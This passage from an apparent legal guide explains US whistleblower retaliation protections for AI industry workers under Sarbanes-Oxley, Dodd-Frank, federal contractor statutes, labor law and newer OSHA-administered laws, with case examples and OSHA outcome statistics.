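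This matters in AI safety work, where a manager can easily present a reassignment as kindness. If the tester reports a false statement to investors and her manager then takes her off the release team, saying "the stress is getting to her", she can argue that her report contributed to the reassignment without proving that the manager's concern was fake.

In February 2025 the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont set aside Murray's verdict again, because the trial judge had defined a contributing factor as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. A majority held that the report must actually have contributed to the decision, and ordered a new trial, 13 years after the bank fired Murray. OSHA's investigations manual uses almost the same wording as the rejected instruction. In those three states, a worker with weak evidence may therefore face a slightly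 harder test in court than at the agency.

### Dodd-Frank and the report to the SEC

Dodd-Frank lets a whistleblower sue in federal court without filing anything with OSHA, and those who win get double back pay. It also prohibits retaliation by any "employer", without section 806's limit to companies with registered securities. Securities-fraud laws apply to private companies when they sell shares, so a worker at a private AI company who reports that it lied to its investors could have a Dodd-Frank claim but no section 806 claim.

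The difficulty is that the act defines a whistleblower as someone who has given the SEC information about a violation of the securities laws. Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty Trust, which owns data centers. He said the company had dismissed him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management, but he had not told the SEC.

Somers pointed out that one clause of Dodd-Frank protects any disclosure that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports to a supervisor. The SEC supported him. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against him because the definition of a whistleblower governs every clause of the section. The Court explained that the clause he relied on still protects someone who has reported both to the SEC and inside the company, and whose employer retaliates over the internal report. Somers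 could not use Sarbanes-Oxley either, because he had missed the deadline for filing a complaint.

Under the ruling, workers who first raise a problem internally, as many companies ask them to, have no Dodd-Frank claim if the company dismisses them before they write to the SEC. A worker who has already written to the SEC can have a claim even if her employer did not know she had, provided the company punished her for an internal report on the same subject.

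Under SEC rules, the worker must report to the agency in writing before the retaliation occurs, and must reasonably believe that the information relates to a possible securities violation. An SEC rule also bars her employer from using a confidentiality agreement to stop her from reporting. That rule became important in the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements.

Dodd-Frank gives a worker six years from the retaliation to sue, or three years from when she knew or should have known the important facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. The wording is awkward, but someone who has just lost her job usually knows the important facts that day, so three years is the safe period to assume.

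### One dismissal under both laws

Suppose the tester works for a listed AI company whose annual report contains the false statement about hospital networks. On 2 March 2026 she emails the head of compliance to say that her tests contradict the report. On 30 March she sends the same evidence to the SEC through its online form. The company dismisses her on 1 May. By the time she wins, she has lost $300,000 in pay.

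| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| First step | OSHA complaint by 28 October 2026 | Lawsuit, safest by 1 May 2029 |
| Earliest day in court | After 180 days without a final decision | At once |
| Causation test | Contributing factor | Probably but-for |
| Back pay | $300,000 plus interest | $600,000 plus interest |
| Damages for distress | Available | Not listed in the act |
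| Jury | Guaranteed by the statute | Not mentioned in the act |
| Arbitration clause in her contract | Cannot block the lawsuit | May send the claim to arbitration |

The but-for entry is less certain than the others. Dodd-Frank forbids retaliation "because of" a protected act, a phrase that usually means but-for causation in federal employment law, and it does not adopt the AIR21 burdens. Federal appeals courts in New York and Philadelphia have held that companies can enforce arbitration clauses against Dodd-Frank retaliation claims.

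If she had written to the SEC on 2 May, the day after her dismissal, she would have only the section 806 claim. She would have only the Dodd-Frank claim if she had missed the October deadline for filing with OSHA, or if the company's shares were not registered.

On the original facts, she should file with OSHA even if she would rather sue at once. The OSHA complaint preserves the easier causation test and the right to a jury trial. After 180 days she can bring both claims in the same lawsuit, though a court would not award her the same lost pay twice.

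### Employees of contractors

For testers and data labelers who work through staffing firms, coverage depends on how section 806 treats contractors. The section forbids retaliation by a public company's contractors, but for years it was unclear whether it protected the contractors' employees. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds had no employees, so if section 806 protected only a public company's employees, it would protect almost no one in a position to see fraud at a mutual fund.

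A federal appeals court ruled against the plaintiffs in 2012. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), holding that employees of a public company's private contractors have the same protection as the company's own employees. The dissenting justices objected that this reading could let a babysitter sue a parent who worked for a public company. The majority thought such cases unlikely and did not decide the outer limits of the protection. The Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) Whistleblower Digest* (2014) describes the 2012 ruling at length but does not mention the reversal.

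OSHA has since taken a narrower view. Its desk aid gives staffing firms and consultants as examples of contractors, but requires the worker's report to concern conduct by or on behalf of the listed company. An employee of a private firm that Alphabet hired to test its models would have a good argument if she reported that Alphabet was hiding the results from investors, but a much weaker one if she reported that her own firm was cheating its landlord.

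Doing business with a listed company doesn't always make an employer a contractor under section 806. In *Griffo v. Book Dog Books*, private textbook sellers had contracts with a listed retailer and a listed bank. The Administrative Review Board held that those contracts alone did not make the sellers contractors, according to the National Law Review's *ARB Affirms Dismissal of SOX Whistleblower Claim Against Non-Public Companies* (2019). A private AI company that only rents computing power from Microsoft, or sells its model through Amazon, could rely on that decision.

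### Which AI developers section 806 covers

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have had registered shares for years, so section 806 applies to all three. Under a 2010 amendment, it also applies to any subsidiary whose finances they include in their consolidated accounts. A worker unsure about a unit of a large group can check the list of significant subsidiaries at the end of the parent's annual report, which is free in the SEC's EDGAR database. In *Garvey v. Administrative Review Board* (2022), a federal appeals court held that section 806 did not protect a Morgan Stanley lawyer working in Hong Kong, so it may not protect Google DeepMind's researchers in London either.

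Section 806 applies to a company once it has registered its shares or other securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, or once section 15(d) requires it to file reports. For a company going public in an ordinary US share offering, coverage starts when the SEC declares its registration statement effective. The duty to report under section 15(d) begins then, and the separate section 12 registration that a stock exchange requires normally takes effect at the same time. Filing a draft with the SEC does not start coverage, and coverage does not depend on the first trade or the close of the sale.

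Anthropic (2026) gives the date as 18 November 2026. Trading was due to begin the following day. If Anthropic had dismissed someone on 17 November for reporting fraud, that person would have no section 806 claim against it as a listed company. Someone dismissed for the same reason on 19 November could have one, and would have until 18 May 2027 to file it.

The law is less clear for a worker who reported a fraud in October and lost her job in December. Section 806 forbids a company with registered securities to dismiss someone for a protected report, and Anthropic had registered securities by December. The company could argue that the report was not protected when she made it. The statute's wording favors the worker, particularly if she reported wire fraud, which is a crime at private companies too.

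SpaceX went public in June 2026. Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) describes it as recently merged with the AI developer xAI. Xinhua's *SpaceX to debut on Nasdaq at 1.77 trln USD valuation* (2026) reports that it priced its shares on 11 June and expected trading to start the next day. As of December 2026, SpaceX is a covered company, and section 806 covers xAI's staff either as its employees or as employees of a consolidated subsidiary. Anyone who lost a job there in the days around the listing can check the SEC's notice of effectiveness on EDGAR, because the pricing date doesn't establish when coverage began.

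OpenAI is still not covered. It filed preliminary paperwork confidentially in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but a confidential draft does not register securities. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave that timetable in early November.

OpenAI's staff are therefore vulnerable in the months before a listing. The company has reason to describe its safety record to future shareholders, but an employee who tells her manager that the description is false cannot ordinarily rely on section 806. Dodd-Frank would protect her only if she had written to the SEC first. California's section 1102.5 could apply, because she would be reporting a suspected breach of federal law.

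She might also argue that Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI brings OpenAI under section 806. The National Law Review's note on *Gloss* warns that a public company's share in a private company's subsidiaries and investments may bring the private company under that section. Microsoft has reported its share of OpenAI's losses in its accounts without consolidating OpenAI as a subsidiary. It is doubtful that this satisfies the words "included in the consolidated financial statements", and it would be unwise to let another deadline pass while relying on this argument.

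Other private companies can come under section 806 without a share sale. A company with more than $10 million in assets must generally register its shares once it has 2,000 shareholders on its books, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Staff who received their shares as pay are left out of these counts. A company that sells bonds to the public may also have to file reports with the SEC. Filing reports voluntarily does not bring a company under the section. Greenberg and colleagues describe the case of New World Pasta, which filed SEC reports only because its lenders required them. Both the Administrative Review Board and a federal appeals court found that the section did not cover the company. The section usually doesn't cover nonprofits either. The Labor Department's digest includes a failed claim against the American Medical Association, which had filed documents about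 its retirement plan with the SEC.

### Baig v. Meta

Attaullah Baig became head of security at WhatsApp, which Meta owns, in 2021. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*, he alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that attackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day. He believed that Meta was breaking securities law and violating a Federal Trade Commission privacy order. He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in January 2024, and later told him that he had reported the company to the SEC. Meta dismissed Baig soon afterwards, in early 2025, in a round of job cuts that it attributed to poor performance.

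Baig filed a complaint with OSHA in January 2025. That September, once the 180 days had passed, he took his claim to the federal court in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Violations of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2025) names Meta, Zuckerberg and four other individuals as defendants. Section 806 allows claims against individual officers and employees, but while the case is still with OSHA, the agency expects a worker to name them or at least make clear that she wants to hold them liable.

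Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the case on 23 March 2026 but left Baig free to try again. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026), Beeler found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported violations of the SEC's rules on cybersecurity disclosures, and had not set out facts to support the elements of securities or wire fraud. Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al* adds that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls, the checks that keep a company's financial records accurate.

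OSHA's desk aid is more favorable to workers because it does not require them to allege every element of a fraud. Baig reported serious security failures at a listed company, as an AI safety tester might, but the court wanted a clearer link between those failures and something the securities laws forbid. A worker can most easily show that link in the original report, by quoting what the company told investors and explaining why it is untrue.

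By late October 2026, more than a year after he reached federal court, Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the court to dismiss it permanently. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argued that he was repeating theories the court had already rejected and still had not shown that the managers responsible knew of his protected reports.

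## Inspectors general, the labor board and other federal routes, up to 2021

Two laws protect employees of federal contractors, which may include privately held AI companies. Both laws cover warnings about danger to the public, which Sarbanes-Oxley does not. Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code applies to companies working for the Defense Department or NASA, and section 4712 of title 41 applies to those working for civilian agencies. Congress passed the civilian law in January 2013 as a four-year trial and made it permanent in December 2016. Workers file retaliation complaints under both laws with an agency's inspector general rather than with OSHA.

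### Warnings of danger at a federal contractor

Under section 4712, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, a contractor may not dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is evidence of certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. They include gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, gross waste of federal money, abuse of authority over a contract or grant, breaches of law related to a contract or grant, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The wording does not require that danger to be related to a contract.

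Suppose the safety tester's company sells chatbot licenses to a federal agency. Her warning that an unreleased model can help someone break into a hospital's network could qualify even though the agency never bought that model. The company would reply that Congress was protecting public contracts, and that the law sends complaints to the inspector general of "the executive agency involved", which implies some connection between the agency and the matter. The wording favors the tester, but her case is safer if she can truthfully add that the agency will receive the same model in its next update.

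The danger must also be substantial and specific. The same phrase appears in the law for federal employees, and a federal appeals court explained it in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a case about a police chief who had warned publicly about understaffing. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be, and it excluded harm that would arise only in speculative or improbable conditions. The tester has a strong case on these factors because she got working instructions after a few attempts and the release was close. A researcher who warns that some future model might escape human control would have trouble showing that the harm was likely or near, however grave it would be.

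She must also tell the right person. The law protects disclosures to members of Congress and congressional committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, the federal employees who oversee the contract, law enforcement, and courts or grand juries. Inside the company, it protects disclosures to anyone responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. Sarbanes-Oxley protects a report to any supervisor, but under this law the tester's email to her own manager might not count unless handling misconduct is part of his job, while the same email to the compliance office would.

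Neither law gives anyone a right to disclose classified information. Both also exclude disclosures by employees of an intelligence agency's contractor if they concern the agency's activities or the employee learned of the problem while working for it. An engineer who finds a dangerous fault while adapting a model for the National Security Agency therefore has no claim under either law.

Self-employed testers will probably face a dispute over whether the law covers them. In *Angeline v. ATCS, PLLC* (FindLaw), a man who had trained disaster-relief staff in Puerto Rico as a subcontractor sued the main contractor under section 4712, and the company argued that only employees of contractors or subcontractors could sue. Since 2016, Congress has also protected "personal services contractors", which helps some individuals but not everyone who invoices for their work.

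### Which AI developers are federal contractors

In December 2022 the Defense Department awarded Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle a shared cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, which runs until 2028. Employees of these companies can fairly easily show that their employer is a contractor. It is less clear whether the companies best known for developing AI models are contractors.

OpenAI won a Pentagon award in June 2025 to build prototypes for office work and combat operations. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a ceiling of $200 million, an initial commitment of just under $2 million and an estimated completion date of July 2026. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, so its defense work has probably continued past July 2026. The Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI awards with the same ceiling in July 2025.

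The June 2025 award may not be a "contract" under these laws. GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* identifies it as an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement that agencies use to attract companies unwilling to follow ordinary purchasing rules. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's training university for purchasing staff, defines other transactions as binding instruments "other than standard procurement contracts, grants, or cooperative agreements". A company could argue that a law covering contracts and grants does not protect an employee working under such an agreement.

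A worker can reasonably argue that the ban on whistleblower retaliation covers other transaction agreements. Arnold & Porter's *DOD's New Rules of the Road* (2018) explains that these agreements are exempt only from laws that apply solely to procurement contracts, and a ban on punishing whistleblowers has little to do with how an agency buys things. As its title indicates, the law-journal article *"Other Transactions" Are Government Contracts* (2019) classifies the agreements as contracts, and OpenAI itself called its award "this contract" when announcing it. The question remains unsettled, but a worker should still file, because she has three years to do so and loses little by trying. She should also check whether her employer has an ordinary contract with any agency, since one is enough to make it a contractor. The government's award database, USAspending, is free to search.

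The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, and the designation was still in force in September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). If the company punished an employee for a report about its earlier federal work, she could still file a complaint, because her claim would depend on the report and the reprisal, not on whether the government was still a customer. But if she made the report after the last contract had ended, the company could argue that it was no longer a contractor.

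At xAI, coverage may depend on which company employs the worker. SpaceX launches spacecraft for NASA and the Defense Department, so its own employees work for a contractor. If a separate xAI subsidiary employs her, she may have to show that the subsidiary holds an award or works as a subcontractor. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, these laws have no clause that covers consolidated subsidiaries.

Smaller firms that sell AI to the military are contractors too. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) concerns a company's claims that it could predict world events. Misleading the government to win work may break the law on federal contracts, so an employee who told the official overseeing a contract that her company had oversold such a product would not need to rely on the danger clause.

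### From the inspector general to a jury

A worker has three years from the reprisal to complain to the inspector general of the agency that holds the contract. *Subpart 203.9* of the Defense Department's purchasing regulations requires a signed complaint that identifies the contractor and the contract, the disclosure and who received it, and the nature and date of the reprisal. It also calls for the violation of law behind the disclosure. A worker who warned of a danger may have no violation to name, so she should write that she disclosed a substantial and specific danger, since the same rules protect that kind of disclosure.

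The inspector general can reject a complaint that is frivolous, falls outside the law, or has already been addressed in another proceeding the worker started. A worker who also has a Sarbanes-Oxley claim therefore risks rejection by waiting for OSHA's decision before going to the inspector general. If the inspector general does not reject the complaint, the office investigates and reports to the worker, the company and the head of the agency, who decides whether to grant relief.

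If the tester lost her job on 1 May 2026 and complained on 1 June, her case would follow these dates:

| Step | Without an extension | With the longest extension she can agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general's report due | 28 November 2026 | 27 May 2027 |
| Agency head's decision due | 28 December 2026 | 26 June 2027 |
| Last day to sue if the agency never decides | 28 December 2028 | 26 June 2029 |

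The agency head can order the company to reinstate her with back pay, compensate her and cover her legal costs. The order takes effect even if the company appeals, unless a court suspends it. She gets the order only after the full investigation, whereas OSHA can order reinstatement on reasonable cause. If the company disobeys, the government can ask a federal court to enforce the order, and the court may add exemplary damages to punish the company.

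If the agency head refuses relief or misses the deadline, the worker can start a new case in federal court, and either side can ask for a jury. She has two years to sue, starting from the refusal or, if the agency issues no decision, from the date the decision was due. A worker who keeps waiting for a late report can therefore lose her right to sue. The jury may also see the inspector general's findings and the refusal, so the investigation matters more than it does under Sarbanes-Oxley.

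The burdens of proof come from the law for federal employees and resemble those of AIR21. The worker can show that her disclosure was a contributing factor by proving that the decision-maker knew about it and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a link. An official's request for her removal is not a defense for the company unless the official had authority to order it and left the company no choice.

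No agreement can waive these rights, but an employee may still have to arbitrate. In *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi held that an employee had to arbitrate his section 4712 claim because the law does not mention arbitration. The Defense Department also cannot award contracts to companies whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from reporting waste, fraud or abuse to its investigators.

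The False Claims Act, which penalizes false demands for federal payment, lets employees, contractors and agents sue in federal court without first going to an inspector general. They have three years to sue if an employer retaliates against them for trying to stop such fraud or for helping a case about it. An employee who wins gets her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. An engineer could use this law if she objected to her AI company billing an agency for safety tests it never ran, but not if she said only that the model was dangerous. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the point require but-for causation, meaning she must prove that the employer would not have acted against her if she hadn't objected. Her claim may therefore be easier to win under the contractor laws.

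### The Veterans Affairs worker and the route for federal employees

Federal employees have their own system, and Congress copied its danger standard and burdens of proof for contractors. They first complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that investigates retaliation in the government. If it closes the case, they have 65 days to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which decides employment disputes in the civil service. They can also appeal if they have heard nothing after 120 days. An administrative judge hears the appeal without a jury, and a federal appeals court can review the board's decision.

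*Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a case that took five years to get past the question of whether the board could hear it. In October 2020 a technology fellow joined the Department of Veterans Affairs to help shorten the wait for disability benefits. The department had an AI tool that was supposed to save three to five days per decision. In March 2021 he told his supervisor that the tool's predictions were wrong. His later analysis of 716,000 claims found that it slowed processing by five days on average, and by nine weeks for complicated claims.

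The department approved his blog post about the problems, but then put the tool back into use in a new package with the same underlying model. He took his objections to the chief technology officer in May. In July the department withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times. The day before the withdrawal, the chief technology officer recommended ending his contract, and the department removed him on 7 July, when his performance rating was "Fully Successful".

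The board dismissed his appeal without deciding whether the department had retaliated. On 22 September 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most of these cases, reversed the dismissal. It found his allegations of gross mismanagement detailed enough, because running an unmodified, faulty tool on live claims could be a serious error beyond reasonable debate. He still has to prove retaliation. A concurring opinion cautioned against discouraging experiments to reduce the backlog.

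The Federal Circuit has been less receptive to complaints about ordinary workplace disagreements. The MSPB's *Case Report July 18 2025* (2025) summarizes *Agboke*, in which the court upheld the dismissal of an appeal because the employee's disagreement with his performance appraisal did not suggest an abuse of authority. Employees also face delays. The MSPB's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a surge in appeals, many over layoffs and dismissals of probationary staff, that put heavy demands on the people who decide cases.

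If the Veterans Affairs worker had worked for a company that built the tool under contract, he could have complained of gross mismanagement of that contract under section 4712. He could have asked for a jury trial about seven months after filing, unless he had agreed to an extension.

### Group complaints to the labor board

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union. An employee acting alone can qualify if she speaks for colleagues or is trying to get them to act with her. Employees can be protected even if they have not reported fraud, a breach of law or a danger, so the Act can cover AI workers whom the other statutes miss.

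It can be hard to link a warning about public safety to working conditions. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The Board found that they were concerned for the patients rather than the staff. AI testers who jointly warn that a model could help build a weapon face the same objection. They would have a better case if they complained that eighty-hour weeks were leaving them too tired to test the model properly, or that managers punished anyone who delayed a launch. Both complaints concern their own working conditions as well as public safety.

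Workers who go public also risk being lawfully fired. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked their station's programs but didn't mention that they were in a dispute with the station over a new union contract. AI workers who publish an open letter about a problem with their company's product should explain how it affects their own jobs, if it does.

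The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline, assign or direct others for the employer. A "team lead" who only passes on instructions may be protected, while someone with a modest title who decides which colleagues get promoted may not be. The act also excludes independent contractors, but it generally covers people employed by a staffing firm.

A worker must file a charge with a regional office of the National Labor Relations Board within six months of the retaliation, and the employer must be served with a copy within the same period. If the regional office finds merit and the parties do not settle, the board's general counsel prosecutes the case before an administrative law judge. The worker pays nothing and may get her job back and recover lost wages. If the general counsel declines to proceed, she can ask for an internal review, but no court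 will overturn the refusal, and she cannot sue the employer herself under the National Labor Relations Act.

Some employers can now delay labor board cases. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi upheld orders that stopped the board from pursuing cases against SpaceX and two other companies while they challenged its structure as unconstitutional. A worker in those states who also has a claim under another law could miss the deadline for that claim by relying on the labor board alone.

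### Antitrust and money-laundering reports to OSHA

Congress used the AIR21 procedure again in two laws at the end of 2020 and the start of 2021. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act protects people who report criminal agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing. The Anti-Money Laundering Act protects people who report money laundering and, since an amendment in December 2022, breaches of economic sanctions. The later AI Whistleblower Protection Act draws heavily on statutes of this kind.

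The antitrust law could protect a recruiter who reports that two AI developers have secretly agreed not to hire each other's researchers, because prosecutors have treated some such agreements as crimes. It does not protect a report that one company has used unfair means to monopolize a market, and it excludes anyone who both planned and started the violation. According to OSHA, the worker has 180 days to file and can bring the claim against the company and its officers, employees, contractors and agents. She can move to federal court if the Labor Department has made no final decision within 180 days of the filing.

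The Anti-Money Laundering Act gives a worker only 90 days to file a complaint. A worker dismissed on 1 May would have until 30 July, so anyone who assumes that all the newer laws follow Sarbanes-Oxley could file three months late. The Act also provides double back pay with interest. OSHA's *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) provides for this amount in the agency's first order, along with reinstatement, compensation and legal fees.

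The rest of the agency procedure follows AIR21. As under Sarbanes-Oxley, the worker can move a delayed case to federal court after 180 days and ask for a jury, even if her employment contract has an arbitration clause. OSHA sends copies of the complaint and its findings to the Treasury Department's financial-crimes office, and the Treasury may take part in the hearing or an appeal.

These protections cover more at a technology company than the law's name suggests. The law protects an employee who reports to the Treasury, the Attorney General, another federal regulator or law-enforcement agency, Congress or her employer, even as part of her normal duties. A report to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to deal with the misconduct, is protected if she reasonably believes the company has broken any rule the Treasury administers. The law also covers job applicants and former employees,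 so a company that blacklists someone after she leaves can face a complaint. It excludes insured banks and credit unions because their staff have separate laws.

The sanctions provisions of the money-laundering law are probably the most useful to AI workers. An account manager could rely on them after reporting that her company had sold model access to a sanctioned Iranian business, as could a finance employee who reported an investment in a Chinese AI developer that broke Treasury restrictions. A report of advanced chip smuggling is less certain to qualify, because the Commerce Department controls those exports under a separate statute that the money-laundering law does not list. The report would need to connect the smuggling to sanctions, laundered money or another Treasury rule.

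## How Labor Department complaints have fared, 2002 to 2026

Workers who file retaliation complaints with OSHA rarely get a formal finding in their favor. About a quarter of the cases OSHA opens end in a settlement, and more than half end in dismissal. OSHA sorts its figures by law, not by industry, so they don't show how workers at AI companies have done.

### The first Sarbanes-Oxley cases

Sarbanes-Oxley was supposed to be different because of its easier causation test. Richard Moberly, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, used freedom-of-information requests to test this. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (Moberly, 2007) analyzed more than 700 decisions by OSHA investigators and administrative law judges. According to The D&O Diary, a blog, he looked at the 470 complaints that workers filed between August 2002 and July 2005, and at 236 appeals within the Labor Department.

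OSHA had decided 361 of the 470 complaints. The Employment Law Group, a law firm, reports that workers won 13 of those 361, or 3.6%. Workers who went on to the department's judges won 6.5% of the time.

Moberly gave two main reasons. First, investigators and judges read the law's limits strictly, and sometimes wrongly, so many workers lost before anyone considered why the employer had dismissed them. A complaint could fail because the worker had filed late or reported the wrong kind of misconduct. Second, Moberly concluded that OSHA had tended to misapply the burden of proof on causation, to the worker's disadvantage. Compliance Week reports that employers won almost 90% of the cases that reached the question of causation.

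Lawyers for employers attributed the low win rate to weak complaints, the Center for Public Integrity (2010) reported. The rate alone can't show whether they were right, because it would be low whether OSHA was rejecting good claims or receiving bad ones. Moberly's reading of the decisions is better evidence because it identifies legal errors, but it doesn't show how many of the losing workers would have won if OSHA had applied the law correctly.

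The pattern continued after his study. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and rejected 1,066 by the end of June 2010. The Center's second count (2011) listed 21 findings for workers and 1,211 dismissals by May 2011. The two counts must have used different definitions, because the total number of findings for workers could not have fallen, but the win rate was about 2% in both.

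In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), the Administrative Review Board eased one of the legal obstacles by dropping a rule that a report had to relate "definitively and specifically" to one of the kinds of fraud that Sarbanes-Oxley lists. Findings for workers did not become more common. From October 2017 to September 2023, OSHA upheld nine Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 466, so it again upheld about 2%.

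### Findings, settlements and dismissals

The most recent full breakdown of outcomes covers the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, which was still the latest year on OSHA's statistics page in May 2026. The table below combines the two kinds of settlement that OSHA counts separately. It includes six years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases because a single year has so few.

| Outcome | All laws, fiscal 2023 | Section 11(c), fiscal 2023 | Sarbanes-Oxley, fiscal 2018–2023 |
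|---|---|---|---|
| Finding for the worker | 23 (0.6%) | 12 (0.4%) | 9 (1.1%) |
| Settlement | 868 (23.8%) | 675 (25.1%) | 156 (19.4%) |
| Dismissal | 2,154 (59.0%) | 1,550 (57.7%) | 466 (58.0%) |
| Withdrawal | 562 (15.4%) | 451 (16.8%) | 83 (10.3%) |
| Move to federal court | 42 (1.2%) | 0 | 89 (11.1%) |
| Total | 3,649 | 2,688 | 803 |

OSHA found in favor of fewer than one worker in a hundred, as the first row shows. Adding settlements, which OSHA also classes as a positive outcome for the worker, raises the figure to 24%. An employer that learns OSHA is about to order reinstatement has a strong reason to settle first, so some of the best cases are counted as settlements rather than findings.

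A settlement doesn't show that the employer retaliated. A company may settle a weak case because paying the worker costs less than several years of lawyers' fees, and a worker with a strong case may accept very little because she has no income. OSHA's tables don't give settlement amounts, so a worker who got her job back with full pay counts the same as one who got two weeks' wages and a neutral reference.

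OSHA's table also doesn't show whether a worker withdrew because she had found another job or because she had lost hope. A dismissal stays in the table even if an administrative law judge later rules for the worker, and the table omits the results of cases that move to federal court. The missing court results matter most for Sarbanes-Oxley, which accounted for 4% of all outcomes over the six years but 27% of the moves to court. If workers with good evidence and good lawyers are the most likely to move to court, OSHA's figures understate how well such workers do.

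The overall share of cases ending in each outcome has long been stable. Safety News Alert reports that from 2005 to 2014 OSHA dismissed 58% of cases, workers withdrew 16%, 22% settled and 2% ended in a finding for the worker. For fiscal 2018 to 2023, the shares were 57%, 16%, 24% and 1%.

Data on complaints under the newer antitrust and money-laundering laws are limited. By September 2023, OSHA had recorded 33 outcomes under the two together. Five were settlements, 20 were dismissals and none was a finding for the worker.

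All these percentages leave out complaints that OSHA never opened for investigation. OSHA's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* lists 14,125 complaints in fiscal 2025, of which OSHA opened 3,352, or about one in four. If those cases end as the 2023 cases did, about 6% of the people who filed will get a settlement or a favorable finding. That figure is a poor guide to the chances of a worker with a well-documented complaint, because many of the 14,125 complaints were about problems not covered by any law OSHA enforces. OSHA has since changed its online form to redirect people with such complaints to the right agency. Screening also removes complaints about workplace safety, OSHA's main subject. The National Law Review cites a Bloomberg BNA study in which only 41% of the workplace safety complaints filed under section 11(c) from 2011 to 2013 passed screening.

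### How long a complaint takes

Congress gave the department 90 days to decide a section 11(c) complaint and 60 days to investigate one under AIR21. OSHA has missed these targets for years. According to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, OSHA took 272 days on average to reach a decision in 2018, and an employer might not hear of a complaint until months after the worker filed it.

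In fiscal 2025, OSHA formed two "Tiger Teams" to work through its oldest cases, and it reports that the average age of an open investigation fell from 187 days to 151. This figure measures how long unfinished cases have been open so far, so it isn't comparable with the 272 days in 2018. A case that takes 300 days is, on average, 150 days old while it is open, so an average age of 151 days could mean that a typical investigation still takes most of a year.

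The average age of requests for OSHA to review dismissed Section 11(c) complaints changed more, falling from 332 days to 85.

The improvement may not last. OSHA planned to complete 2,574 investigations in fiscal 2026, about a fifth fewer than the 3,245 it completed the year before. If it opened as many new cases as in 2025, its backlog would grow by almost 800 cases. Its 2026 target for the average age of an open case was 260 days, far longer than the average it had just achieved.

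The investigation is also only the first stage of a complaint. Robert Gordon, a tugboat captain, lost his job in March 2022. He said his employer had punished him for reporting safety violations to the Coast Guard, and the company said he had done unauthorized welding above the fuel tanks. According to the court opinion in Law.co's *Centerline Logistics Corp. v. United States Department of Labor* (2026), Gordon complained to OSHA in September 2022 under a law that protects seafarers. OSHA found in his favor in May 2024, after 19 months, and ordered the company to reinstate him. The company objected, and the hearing was postponed from July 2025 to March 2026 and then to October 2026, more than four years after he lost his job.

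### Staff, money and outside audits

The number of investigators fell from 100 in 2014 to 76 at the end of 2018, according to Ogletree Deakins. OSHA's budget documents count everyone in the whistleblower program, which had the equivalent of 145 full-time staff in 2023, 130 in 2024 and 114 in 2026. For 2025, one document lists 114 in one table and 141 in another, and labels the higher figure as actual staffing. Conn Maciel Carey uses the lower figure and says staffing fell to 114 in 2025, but most of the drop may have come a year later.

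Congress cut the program's funding by 13%, from $26 million for fiscal 2025 to $22.5 million for 2026. The administration asked for $16.7 million for 2027, mainly because it plans to transfer cases to the Office of Civil Rights. OSHA argues that the other laws it enforces have slowed its section 11(c) cases. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) quotes Richard Miller, a former labor policy director for House Democrats, as saying that the transferred cases "are going to rot" under the plan. It also quotes a lawyer at Conn Maciel Carey, who pointed out that complaints often rely on both section 11(c) and another law.

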